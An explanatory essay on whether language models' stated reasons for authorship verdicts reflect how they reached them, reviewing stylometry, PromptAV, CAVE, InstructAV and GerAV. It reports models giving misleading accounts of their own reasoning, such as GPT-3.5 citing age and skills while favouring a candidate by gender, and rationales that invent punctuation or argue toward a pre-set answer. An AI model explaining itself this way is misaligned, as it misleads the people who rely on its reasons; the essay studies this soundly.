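# Are Language Models' Stylistic Explanations of Authorship Faithful?

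## What does it mean for an explanation of authorship to be faithful?

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. Authorship attribution is the task of naming a text's author, with or without a list of candidates. *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the uses, such as linking anonymous social media accounts, narrowing down suspects, supporting evidence in court and exposing academic dishonesty. Linguists who read closely and programs that count features of style have long done this work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt it too. Given two texts, a model returns a verdict ("same author" or "different authors") and, on request, a rationale, the text it gives as its reasons. A rationale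 typically goes through a handful of style categories, such as tone and mood, expressions and idioms, or punctuation, and can read much like an expert's notes.

Stylometry, the older tradition, measures writing style by counting features of a text. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, traces authorship analysis to the assumptions that each person has a distinctive idiolect, or personal way of using the language, and that its features recur steadily enough from text to text to allow comparison. Stylometrists often count unremarkable features, such as character n-grams (short runs of letters, spaces and punctuation marks) and above all function words like "the", "of" and "but". Writers choose function words mostly without thinking, which makes these words hard to disguise.

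The best-known measure is Burrows' Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002. For each of the *n* most frequent words, an analyst works out how far a text departs from the norm:

z(word, text) = (frequency in the text − mean frequency in the corpus) ÷ standard deviation in the corpus

Delta is then the average absolute difference between the two texts' z-scores over the *n* words. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of words on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. A text at 6% has a z-score of 2, which differs by 0.2 from the z-score of a text at 6.1% and by 3 from that of a text at 4.5%. A small Delta means that two texts depart from the norm in the same directions and by similar amounts. The calculation needs a background corpus, a large collection of other people's texts, to establish that norm.

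Features that are weak evidence of authorship individually can be strong evidence together. Mikros recounts that twelve items, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", connected the Unabomber's manifesto to the other writings of Ted Kaczynski, the American mail bomber. Plenty of people use each of these, so the evidence was that one writer used all twelve.

### One pair of texts, four questions

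Suppose a model receives two short texts (both invented):

> The kettle took ages to boil; the lid stuck as well. Back to square one, I suppose.

> The train was forty minutes late again; nobody apologised. I suppose I'll just have to grin and bear it.

The verdict is "same author", with this rationale:

> Both texts have a resigned, mildly ironic tone. Each uses a stock idiom, "back to square one" in the first and "grin and bear it" in the second. Both join two short statements with a semicolon.

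Is it a good explanation? That depends on which of four things the reader wants from it.

A rationale is **grounded** if its statements about the texts are true of them. This one is mostly grounded. Anyone can find the semicolons and the idioms in the texts, but tone is a matter of judgement, and nobody could refute a reader who found the second text merely annoyed. Zeng and colleagues want forensic systems to avoid such features. They require a feature to be traceable, meaning that its value comes from reproducible evidence in the text, and they reject "formality" because reasonable observers can examine the same text and disagree. The first sentence of the rationale would fail that standard. Even a grounded rationale may not support its verdict. If we changed the verdict to "different authors" and kept the same three sentences, they would be as true as before but would count against the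 verdict.

A rationale is **consistent** if its parts point to the model's verdict. A reader can check this without opening the texts, so a consistent rationale can still misdescribe them. If the third sentence had said that both texts use brackets, the rationale would have been just as consistent but partly false. Ramnath, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *CAVE*, trained a small language model to write structured rationales of this kind, and their annotators found that some described punctuation marks that were not in the documents.

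A rationale is **faithful** if it reports what actually led the model to its verdict. We can't tell whether it does from the two texts or the three sentences alone. Both texts are complaints about small misfortunes, and both contain "I suppose", which the rationale leaves out. Perhaps the shared subject or that phrase decided the verdict, and the model would still have answered "same author" if the semicolons had been full stops. In that case the rationale is grounded and consistent but unfaithful. An intervention test can give evidence about faithfulness by changing one feature of the input and checking whether the verdict changes. A rationale can also be faithful without being grounded. If a model mistakes a comma for a semicolon and the mistake decides the verdict, a rationale that mentions the semicolon reports the real cause, even though the text has a comma there.

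The last property concerns writers more than the model. A feature is **diagnostic** if texts by the same author share it much more often than texts by different authors do. The natural measure is the probability that two texts by one person share the feature, divided by the probability that two texts by different people share it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of same-author pairs and 50% of different-author pairs have semicolons in common. The ratio is 1.2, so for someone who starts at even odds, the shared semicolon raises the probability of a common author to about 55%. A quirk shared by 10% of same-author pairs and 0.5% of different-author pairs has a ratio of 20 and raises that probability to about 95%. The explanation "both use a semicolon" would be worded the same whether the semicolon's ratio was 1.2 or 20.

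A rationale can cite a feature that is present in the texts and supports the verdict but is not diagnostic of the writer. In one of the collections that Ramnath and colleagues used, the fan-fiction documents that the annotators saw all had a double quotation mark where an apostrophe belonged, so that "it's" came out as it"s. CAVE's rationales treated this fault as a sign of shared authorship, and it may well have influenced the model. But the fault came from the collection and had nothing to do with the writer. Two fan-fiction passages that Zeng and colleagues print as an example of different authors have the same fault, with can"t in one and didn"t in the other.

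Shared absences pose the same problem. In one CAVE rationale, the lack of acronyms in both texts counts towards a common author, although the next sentence includes the caveat that no firm conclusion follows. The annotators would have marked the category as undecided, for lack of information. Yet an absence can be informative. In another example from Zeng and colleagues, two passages by one author both lack commas, which is unusual in written English. Telling these two cases apart requires a background corpus as well as the pair of texts.

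A rationale can also cite a diagnostic feature and still be unfaithful. If the kettle text and the train text shared a rare misspelling, a rationale that cited it would offer a good reason to suspect one writer, even if the misspelling had played no part in the model's verdict.

### Faithful to the texts or to the model

Calling an explanation "faithful to the evidence" is therefore ambiguous. In research on automatic summaries, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) uses the word for a summary's fidelity to the document it condenses. Research on explanation uses it for fidelity to the model's reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both definitions. An authorship rationale can be faithful in one sense but not the other, so both need testing. Here, "grounded" refers to the first sense and "faithful"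 only to the second.

The same output can be faithful or merely correct. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives an example from systems that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. Asked for the capital of Germany, a system answers "Berlin" and cites a document that contains this fact. The system may have taken the answer from the document, or the model may have had it from training and then found a document that agreed. The citation is correct in both cases but faithful only in the first, and the output is identical. Similarly, an authorship analyst can't tell from a model's true remark about semicolons whether the model used them to identify the author.

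The usual definition of faithfulness goes back at least to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), and a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024), restates it. In the wording that Zeng and colleagues carry over to authorship, an explanation "should accurately represent the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Zeng and colleagues assert that language models' explanations of their predictions do not meet this standard. They use this premise to motivate a different kind of system and do not test it. Whether it holds for authorship rationales is an empirical question.

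"Reasoning process" is also vague, and researchers have defined it more precisely in different ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. If the rationale above is faithful, reading it should help someone guess the verdict after the semicolons are removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general requirement is incompletely specified, so reasonable tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their analysis covers explanations that select or score parts of the input, but the invented pair illustrates a similar problem. One test deletes the idioms and semicolons and checks whether the verdict weakens. Another keeps only the idioms and semicolons and checks whether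 the verdict stays the same. If either "I suppose" alone or the idioms and semicolons alone would be enough for the model to reach its verdict, the rationale fails the first test and passes the second.

Calling an explanation simply "faithful" or "unfaithful" is usually too crude. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it differs from the model's actual process. They ask instead how faithful a method is, for which tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

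### Why a convincing rationale proves little

The same paper distinguishes faithful explanations from **plausible** ones, which people find convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, since the judge has no cue to distrust it. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 favoured whichever of two candidates for a nursing job was the woman, but its explanations cited age and skills and never gender.

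Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings cannot establish faithfulness. People need explanations because they do not understand the model, so they can only judge whether an explanation sounds right. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions with the highlights because sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though none of them reflect how the system reached its answer. Similarly, a linguist's approval of a rationale about tone and idiom shows that the rationale sounds right, but it is very little evidence of how the model identified the author.

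In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe language models' explanations of their own decisions as highly plausible but questionably faithful. They give three reasons for doubt. First, a model has no access to the internal process that produced its answer, and it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. Second, asking for an explanation may change the decision. Third, models can produce coherent but misleading reasons because of bias, invention or a tendency to agree with the user. These reasons justify suspicion but do not prove that the explanations are unfaithful. A model that cannot observe its own workings could still mention the right features if the same features shaped both its verdict and its explanation.

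They propose also judging explanations by actionability, meaning whether the explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. They say that actionability complements faithfulness but does not replace it, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This position is somewhat at odds with their recommendation, elsewhere in the paper, to treat a model's explanation as an argument for a human to weigh, whether or not it reflects the model's reasoning.

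The second one is tempting in authorship verification because readers can check the texts for the features a rationale cites, such as semicolons, without asking how the model reached its verdict. If the features are present and diagnostic, the argument holds on its own. But readers then have to judge it without relying on the model's accuracy. Suppose that a model's verdicts are right 85% of the time on test cases. That figure measures the process that produced the verdicts. If the rationale describes some other process, the figure is not evidence for the rationale, and the reader knows neither how reliable the argument is nor how the model reached its verdict.

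### Who asks for reasons

In US federal courts, the *Daubert* standard, which comes from a 1993 Supreme Court case and was extended by *Kumho Tire* in 1999, directs judges to consider whether an expert's technique is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use and how widely specialists accept it. Mikros writes that gains from language models will be of limited value in forensic work if experts cannot explain, in terms a court can follow, why a system reached its conclusion. An unfaithful rationale does not provide that explanation, because it does not describe how the system reached its conclusion. Ramnath and colleagues point out that judges, university officials and intelligence analysts cannot act merely because "a system said so". A student accused of handing in someone else's essay also needs the reasons,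 because they are the only part of the case the student can contest.

Much of the research exists because the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, wanted such reasons. In September 2022 it launched HIATUS (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure). According to IARPA's *HIATUS* page, the programme was planned to last 45 months in three phases, with attribution systems competing against privacy systems that rewrite texts to hide who wrote them. Evaluators would test the attribution systems on a sealed multilingual collection and assess explainability using a protocol that contractors, testers and government partners would draw up together. HIATUS funded both CAVE and the work of Zeng and colleagues.

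The launch notice from IARPA's parent body, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022), set the goal of explanations that let novice users understand, trust and verify an attribution. Trust is the easiest of these to achieve, since a plausible rationale may be enough. Verification is harder because a novice can confirm that two texts both contain semicolons but has no background corpus to show how many other writers use them.

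## How do language models produce a verdict and its reasons?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the instructions, the two texts and what it has already written. The verdict can therefore depend on the written analysis only if the analysis comes first. Researchers have built systems that write the analysis first and systems that write the verdict first, and one of the most accurate recent systems writes no analysis.

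### Analysis first, verdict last

*Who Wrote it and Why?* (Hung, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAV, which Ramnath and colleagues believe was the first method to produce authorship rationales in ordinary language. It is a single prompt in which the model must give "a general assessment of the likelihood" that one person wrote both texts, scored from 0 to 1 with "a moderate level of strictness in scoring". The prompt lists eight things to consider: punctuation; special characters and capital letters; acronyms and abbreviations (such as "def" for "definitely"); writing style; expressions and idioms; tone and mood; sentence structure; and anything else relevant. Finally, the model must "devise a plan to solve the problem", carry it out step by step and only then "show the confidence score".

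Models asked for a yes-or-no answer tend to answer "no" for most pairs of texts. Hung and colleagues therefore ask for a score instead, and count a pair as "same author" if its score is above a threshold they set. They reported accuracy at the threshold that worked best on the test pairs, which for PromptAV was between 0.2 and 0.3. So the model can write that a common author is unlikely and give the pair 0.35, and the pair will still count as "same author". In such cases the verdict depends partly on the researchers' choice of threshold, which the rationale doesn't take into account.

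They tested the prompt with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 pairs of film reviews from IMDb62, a standard collection, with almost equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. PromptAV was right 58.7% of the time. The instruction "Let's think step by step" gave 52.4%, barely better than guessing. With two worked examples in the prompt, PromptAV reached 66.7%, but with four it fell to 63.5%. Longer lists of nine to twelve features gave between 56.4% and 60.2%, so the exact list did not matter much. They also tested PromptAV on reviews that a program had reworded to hide the writer's style, and accuracy dropped by less than a point. They take this as a sign of robustness, but accuracy had little room to fall because it started only about nine points above chance.

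The list can change the verdict as well as the terms used to explain it. GPT-3.5 compared two reviews, one of a western and one of a film about Hercules. Under the step-by-step instruction, it gave the pair a score of 0.3, with differences in subject and style as the stated reason. Under PromptAV, it gave the same pair 0.7. It scored punctuation, capitals, abbreviations and writing style separately, skipped idioms, tone and sentence structure, and added vocabulary, which was not on the list.

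Hung and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate the worked examples because writing them by hand was impractical. They gave it pairs of texts with the final score already filled in, 0.9 for the same author and 0.1 for different authors, and told it to show the steps "so that this score is achieved". GPT-4 therefore wrote each analysis to fit a score it already had, even though the analysis comes before the score in the finished example. The examples show a model that imitates them how to argue towards a fixed answer, which is a different skill from working one out.

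Linguistically Informed Prompting, or LIP, appeared the following year. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, required a reply in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The first field, "analysis", holds the reasoning, and the second, "answer", is either True or False. They compared four prompts:

- The barest reads: "Verify if two input texts were written by the same author."
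- The style prompt adds that the model should analyse writing style, "disregarding the differences in topic and content".
- The grammar prompt instead directs attention to grammatical style.
- LIP keeps the wording of the style prompt and adds ten features that forensic linguists use: phrasal and modal verbs, punctuation, rare words, affixes, quantities, humour, sarcasm, typing errors and misspellings.

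Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two film reviews by the same person, one of a teen comedy and one of a Stephen King adaptation. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 answered False and cited the difference in genre, though it mixed up which review was which. With LIP, it answered True and cited the conversational tone, the asides in brackets and jokes such as "corny (no pun intended)". The style and grammar prompts both produced the wrong answer. They chose this pair to show LIP at its best, but accuracy in their tests did generally rise with more guidance. Each run used only 30 pairs from each of two collections, blogs and company emails, so one pair could change the accuracy on a collection by more than three percentage points.

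*InstructAV* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ran a larger test of LIP, using it as a baseline on 1,000 pairs from each of three collections. With GPT-4-Turbo, LIP was right on 73.2% of the film review pairs, 61.2% of the tweet pairs and 63.2% of the Yelp review pairs. With two open models, LLaMA-2-70B and Mistral-7B, its accuracy was between 50.7% and 55.4%. These two models could follow the instruction to discuss modal verbs and sarcasm, but the discussion hardly helped them tell authors apart.

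### A form with eight headings

PromptAV and LIP let the model organise its analysis freely, which makes the results hard to compare or to check by program. Ramnath and colleagues' CAVE instead uses a JSON format with a field for each of PromptAV's eight style categories. The model fills each field with a short sub-explanation that ends with YES, NO or MAYBE, according to whether the two texts are similar in that respect. It then gives a "final score" between 0 and 1 and an "output", the verdict, which must be YES or NO. Because the labels are separate from the prose, a program can count them and check that they agree with the verdict.

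In one published example, the model compares two film reviews and marks abbreviations and idioms YES, punctuation and sentence structure MAYBE, and the other four categories NO. It gives a final score of 0.375 and a verdict of NO. Counting each YES as one and each MAYBE as a half, then dividing by eight, gives the same score. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to do this calculation, and the match in a single example may be a coincidence. But if the model did add up its labels, it based the score directly on its written analysis, and a freer format would have hidden that connection.

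Ramnath and colleagues also used the form to train a smaller model. Police forces and intelligence agencies often can't send confidential texts to a company's servers, so the researchers wanted a system that runs on the user's own machine. No human-written authorship explanations existed to train it on, so they had GPT-4-Turbo fill in the form twice for each of roughly 1,800 pairs from each of three collections: film reviews, blogs and fan fiction. They didn't give it the right answers because they wanted unbiased rationales. They then threw out replies that broke the format or whose labels or score contradicted the verdict, which left between 2,159 and 2,724 per collection. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on these replies, which means they trained the existing model further until it produced similar forms itself.

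The filters tested whether a reply was well formed and consistent, but not whether the verdict was right. Llama could therefore learn wrong verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo, as long as they came with coherent reasons. It also learned the reasons only as text to reproduce. The training never compared them with what had actually decided GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts, so if the reasons were unfaithful, the training could not detect it.

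These are the accuracies that Ramnath and colleagues reported, in per cent, on 1,000 balanced pairs per collection:

| Method | Film reviews (IMDB62) | Blogs | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and character counts with a classifier | 59.7 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, "think step by step" | 73.6 | 62.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, PromptAV | 73.0 | 62.2 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CAVE's form | 67.6 | 57.7 | 52.2 |
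| GPT-4-Turbo, CAVE's form with worked examples | 71.3 | 64.0 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on step-by-step answers | 65.7 | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on PromptAV answers | 76.2 | 61.3 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3-8B trained on CAVE's form (CAVE) | 74.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |

CAVE came first only on fan fiction, where its lead of 0.9 points over GPT-4-Turbo is too small to mean much on 1,000 pairs. This was still a respectable result for a model that fits on one graphics card. No method tested did well on blogs or fan fiction, where even the best was wrong more than a third of the time.

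GPT-4-Turbo did poorly with the bare form because many of its replies didn't meet the scoring rules, which required a clear YES or NO in valid JSON. On fan fiction, 148 of its 1,000 replies broke the format and 103 gave MAYBE as the final verdict. Worked examples almost eliminated these errors. The drop from 57.0% to 52.2% is therefore poor evidence that filling in a form makes a model worse at judging authorship.

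### Verdict first, analysis afterwards

InstructAV, which Hu and colleagues developed at about the same time, reverses the order and puts the verdict first. The model is instructed to decide whether the two texts have the same author and then to "provide an analysis based on writing styles." It begins with "The correct answer is yes" (or "no") and continues with a paragraph under each of eleven headings. Most of these match PromptAV's, and the additions include regional varieties of language and whether the writer joins or separates compound words.

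ChatGPT wrote the training explanations, again after being given the answer. Hu and colleagues told it whether each pair of texts had the same author, then asked it to "explain why they are written by different authors", or by the same one. ChatGPT sometimes contradicted the label, so they searched its replies for set phrases and kept only the replies that matched. From 20,000 pairs per collection, they kept 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and they fine-tuned three open models of about seven billion parameters on the training pairs. ChatGPT was therefore arguing for an answer it had been given rather than explaining a verdict of its own, and InstructAV learned to produce that kind of text.

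Some of the resulting reasons are strange. Under the heading "characters style", which is listed near special characters and spelling, ChatGPT wrote about the characters in the films. The trained model does much the same, and in one printed example it cites, as a stylistic similarity, that both texts "mention specific actors and their roles". Every text in that collection is about films or television, so this would be true of almost any two of them.

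The best version, built on LLaMA-2-7B, was right on 93.7% of film reviews, 74.5% of tweets and 69.3% of Yelp reviews. Its film-review accuracy is far above CAVE's 74.1% on the same kind of text, but may partly reflect familiarity with the writers, since the reviews come from only 64 people. If Hu and colleagues drew the training and test pairs at random from the same pool, as they describe, the model was almost certainly trained on other writing by the people in the test set and could have learned their individual habits. That is harder with Yelp's 1,000 authors, where accuracy was 24 points lower.

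### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a German benchmark, is a stricter test of verification. It contains over 400,000 pairs of posts from Twitter and Reddit, and no author appears in both the training and the test data. In some pairs both posts come from the same subject area, and in others they come from different ones. One part of the benchmark combines all of a user's posts to give the systems more text.

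Their best system is Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, which they fine-tuned on a mixture of all the data. The prompt consists of the question "Are the following two texts written by the same author?", the two texts, and the word "Answer". The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" and take the more probable one as its verdict. The model gives no rationale, and the researchers list the lack of interpretable features as a limitation of their work.

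This system reached an average F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of "same author" verdicts that are right with the share of same-author pairs that the system finds. The best of the older methods, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its style and compares the two lists, scored 0.74. The best open language model without fine-tuning scored 0.66. On a smaller set of 480 pairs, Gemma beat GPT-5 by 3 percentage points in accuracy and by 0.08 in F1. The wider gap in F1 may mean that GPT-5 missed many same-author pairs, which would match the bias towards answering "no" that Hung and colleagues found in earlier models.

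Performance depends heavily on text length. Kiefer and colleagues report F1 scores that rise from about 0.78 for texts of 25 words to nearly 1 at 900 words. They excluded texts shorter than 25 words, which would have ruled out both the kettle text and the train text. Subject matter and training language also affect performance. Across all systems, F1 was 0.06 lower when the two posts came from different subject areas. A model trained on English tweets scored 0.70 on German ones, compared with 0.82 for a model trained on German.

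GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and is no longer a guide to what the strongest models can do. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models with one prompt on a related task, telling human from AI writing. A model had to judge correctly both whether a human or an AI came up with a text's ideas and which of them wrote its prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, did this for 27% of documents, GPT-5.2, from December 2025, for 59%, and the best models of November 2026 for 91%. Verification may not have improved at the same rate, since comparing two human writers is a different skill. But the gap between GPT-5 and a fine-tuned Gemma is unlikely to hold for models released a year later. Some of these newer models can also name the author of a text, so they could reach a verdict on a pair without comparing styles.

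A model can give a good verdict without explaining it, which complicates the study of explanations. Gemma takes two posts and outputs a single word, and it is more accurate than GPT-5 was under any of the three prompts that Kiefer and colleagues tried. It never has to state what it has learned about German writers.

### Observations with strengths and quotations

The most detailed recent format for reasons comes from the same work by Desai and colleagues, who use it to decide whether a human or an AI wrote a text, to name the AI model, and to name the human author. None of these tasks is verification, since the model sees only one text, but the format would be easy to use for verification too.

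Under "key observations" the model must list every major feature it has noticed. Each entry has five parts:

- the feature, in one sentence
- what it points to, such as "human", "AI" or a particular author
- its strength: low, medium or high
- a passage from the text, which the model must copy exactly
- why the feature points that way.

In the next section, "reasoning", the model compares the strong and weak evidence and assesses whether it all supports the same conclusion. In the last section, "decisive factor(s)", it identifies what decided the verdict and explains why that outweighed the rest. The prediction itself consists of a few short fields. In the human-or-AI task, these are the share of the ideas and the share of the prose that AI produced, each from 0 to 1, and a label for each.

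Unlike CAVE's form, this one lets the model choose which features to discuss. CAVE's form requires an entry on acronyms even if neither text has any, and it records the same YES whether the texts share a quirk or both lack the feature. With strength ratings, a model can include a weak similarity and mark it as weak. Because the quotations are exact, a reader or a simple search can confirm that the words are in the text. The strength ratings are still the model's own judgment and are not based on a background corpus.

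The line about decisive factors goes further than the earlier formats because it describes the model's own decision. CAVE's sub-explanations describe the texts under each heading, without stating how much each one counted toward the verdict. A statement that a factor was decisive can be false even when every quotation is accurate. It also provides a specific claim for an intervention test to check.

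### When the reasons can shape the verdict

InstructAV states its verdict first, as in "The correct answer is yes", and then writes eleven paragraphs of explanation, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. It may still name the right features. But the model generates the explanation as a continuation of the verdict, and it was trained to follow a "yes" with similarities and a "no" with differences. The explanation will therefore nearly always fit the verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct.

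Training a model to write explanations could affect its verdicts even when the explanation comes after the verdict. Hu and colleagues trained each of their models twice, once on verdicts alone and once on verdicts followed by explanations. OPT-6.7B scored 52.4% on tweets without explanations and 71.4% with them, and LLaMA-1-7B scored 64.8% and 82.5% on film reviews. Their best model, LLaMA-2-7B, gained only 2.3 points on film reviews and half a point or less elsewhere. Training on explanations of style may have helped the weaker models detect it. However, the comparison isn't clean, because the two versions were tested on different pairs. The explaining version was tested only on pairs for which ChatGPT had written an explanation that matched the true answer, and these may well have been easier.

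The same authors found that InstructAV's verdicts were more accurate where human raters had scored its explanations highest, and took this as support for training on explanations. In each collection, they compared the 25 highest-rated of 100 examples with the 25 lowest-rated. The higher-rated group had one more correct verdict on film reviews and three more each on tweets and Yelp reviews. The correct verdicts could instead explain the higher ratings, since it is easier to write a convincing case for the right answer.

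In PromptAV, LIP and CAVE, the model writes its analysis before its verdict, so the analysis can influence the verdict, but it may not. The model has read both texts before it writes its first word, and may already lean strongly towards one answer. In that case the analysis justifies a decision the model has in effect already made. Ramnath and colleagues themselves describe CAVE's explanations as post hoc, meaning that they justify a verdict after the fact, even though the model writes them first.

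One of their experiments suggests that the analysis does affect the verdict. In the training data, the punctuation category ended in MAYBE for 59% to 68% of pairs, far more often than any other category. It seemed to contribute little, so the authors removed it and retrained the model, but accuracy fell on all three collections. The sentences about punctuation may have held useful information that the label MAYBE left out, and the model may have used them to reach its verdict. Or the model may simply have learned more from training on fuller answers. Retraining without the category changes both the analysis the model can use and the answers it learns from, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

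Tests that change only the prompt, and not the model, give better evidence that asking for reasons can change verdicts. Desai and colleagues report that asking for key observations raised accuracy in the human-or-AI task. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written the prose, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol became more than 10 points better at recognising that the ideas were human, so at least one in ten of its verdicts on those texts must have changed. Kiefer and colleagues found the opposite effect in verification, where GPT-5 did worse when asked to analyse the texts first, using a version of LIP, than when asked only for a yes or no. LIP also tells the model which features to look at and to ignore the topic, so the drop may come from those instructions rather than from writing an analysis.

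Both results concern the effect of asking for reasons, which can help even if the written reasons play no part in the verdict. Recent models usually produce a long private chain of reasoning before their visible answer. A model told to list observations with quotations may search the text more carefully during that stage, which would raise accuracy even if the verdict came first in the visible reply. Desai and colleagues put the explanation format before the prediction format in their outline of the prompt, but their account of the model-naming task has each model giving its answer and "then" its observations. When reasoning is hidden, the order of the visible reply is weaker evidence of whether the reasons came before the decision than it was for InstructAV. Of the five models that they asked to name human authors, only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a chain of reasoning that the researchers could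 read. The others may have reached a decision before producing the analysis, even if the analysis appears above the verdict.

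## Are the described features present in the texts?

Anyone who has the two texts can check whether a rationale's statements about them are true, whatever part the rationale played in the verdict. Ramnath and colleagues had annotators check this for CAVE, their fine-tuned Llama model that fills in a form with eight style categories. Judging such rationales takes training and practice, so they used in-house annotators instead of crowd workers. They took 50 pairs of texts from each of their three collections (film reviews, blogs and fan fiction), and three annotators assessed the rationale for each pair. Each rationale has one entry per category, so there were 1,200 entries in all.

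The annotators scored each entry on three properties:

- **Details:** do the things it mentions occur in the texts, or did the model invent them?
- **Factual correctness:** is the description right? An entry that calls a humorous text serious fails here.
- **Label consistency:** does the entry fit the YES, NO or MAYBE at its end?

They gave 1 if an entry fully had the property, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not, and they could also answer "I don't know". The published figures count the entries that all three annotators accepted, out of 150 per category:

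| Style category | Details | Factual correctness | Label consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 63 | 103 | 125 |
| Special characters and capitals | 87 | 116 | 136 |
| Abbreviations and acronyms | 110 | 124 | 135 |
| Sentence structure | 126 | 133 | 141 |
| Expressions and idioms | 130 | 137 | 138 |
| Writing style | 136 | 137 | 145 |
| Tone and mood | 140 | 138 | 145 |
| Any other relevant aspect | 142 | 127 | 120 |
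| All categories | 77.8% | 84.6% | 90.4% |

The first column comes closest to measuring whether a rationale is grounded. Punctuation did worst, and its lowest score was on film reviews, where 15 of 50 entries were accepted. For acronyms, accepted entries ranged from 25 of 50 on blogs to 47 of 50 on fan fiction. The fan fiction score may be high because stories seldom contain acronyms, which makes "neither text uses any" a safe thing to write.

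### What the percentages measure

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that CAVE invents details in 22.2% of cases, the remainder after the 77.8%. But that remainder also includes entries to which only one of the three annotators objected, and it may include some where an annotator answered "I don't know". An entry with one invented detail among several real ones counts the same as a wholly invented one. The researchers don't report how often the annotators agreed, so a reader can't separate these cases.

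Requiring all three annotators to approve an entry makes every category look worse, but it can't explain the gap between punctuation and tone. At least one annotator withheld approval from 87 of the 150 punctuation entries. If only one did so each time, 19% of the individual judgements (87 of 450) were negative. If all three did so each time, 58% were. The same calculation for tone and mood gives between 2% and 7%, so even the lowest possible figure for punctuation is well above the highest for tone.

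That doesn't prove the model is worse at punctuation, because punctuation entries give annotators more to object to. One entry lists commas, parentheses and quotation marks in both texts, and dashes and colons in the second. That makes eight claims, and a single false one makes the whole entry wrong. Suppose a model got every kind of claim right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its entries would be faultless 43% of the time if they contained eight claims and 90% of the time if they contained one. The actual figures for punctuation and tone are 42% and 93%, roughly what we would expect from a model that is equally reliable on both but makes more claims about punctuation.

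Claims about tone are also harder to refute, so annotators may well have accepted a description such as "casual and somewhat contemplative". The details column therefore favours categories in which the model makes few checkable claims.

The overall factual correctness score of 84.6% has a different problem, because it depends on both whether CAVE's descriptions of the texts are true and whether its arguments are sound. On a sample sheet that showed annotators how to score, one CAVE explanation is that two blog posts probably have different authors because their subjects differ. The subjects do differ, but the entry gets only half marks for factual correctness because "difference in content doesn't mean different authors". Similar deductions may explain why the last category, where CAVE's explanations were often about subject matter, scored 142 for details but only 127 for factual correctness.

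### Invented marks and misplaced phrases

Annotators had to write a comment whenever they gave 0.5 or 0, and the published comments show several kinds of mistake. Some entries listed parentheses, ellipses or other marks that did not occur in the texts. One entry quoted "buttload of dishes" and "nagged the darn thing out of Shawn" as expressions used in both texts, though they appeared only in the first. Another gave "relly", a misspelling of "really", as an example of missing capital letters. In another entry, CAVE cited the absence of acronyms as a sign of a formal tone, which is a weak inference about any text and wrong if the text is informal.

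These mistakes call for different checks. Searching for a bracket is enough to expose an invented one. For "buttload of dishes", the checker has to search each text separately, because a search of both together would find the phrase. "Relly" is quoted correctly from the right text but described wrongly, so a search would not catch the error.

CAVE probably learned some of these tendencies from GPT-4-Turbo, which generated its training data. Ramnath and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4-Turbo's rationales and found invented punctuation in 10 and factual errors in 16. Their filters did not compare any rationale with the texts it described, so CAVE learned from invented details as well as real ones.

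### Do models handle individual characters badly?

Ramnath and colleagues suggest that language models are bad at punctuation and capitals because these features concern individual characters rather than broad stretches of text. A token often covers several characters, so a model does not directly receive a word's spelling. That could explain confusion over "relly". It explains invented brackets less well, since common punctuation marks usually have their own tokens.

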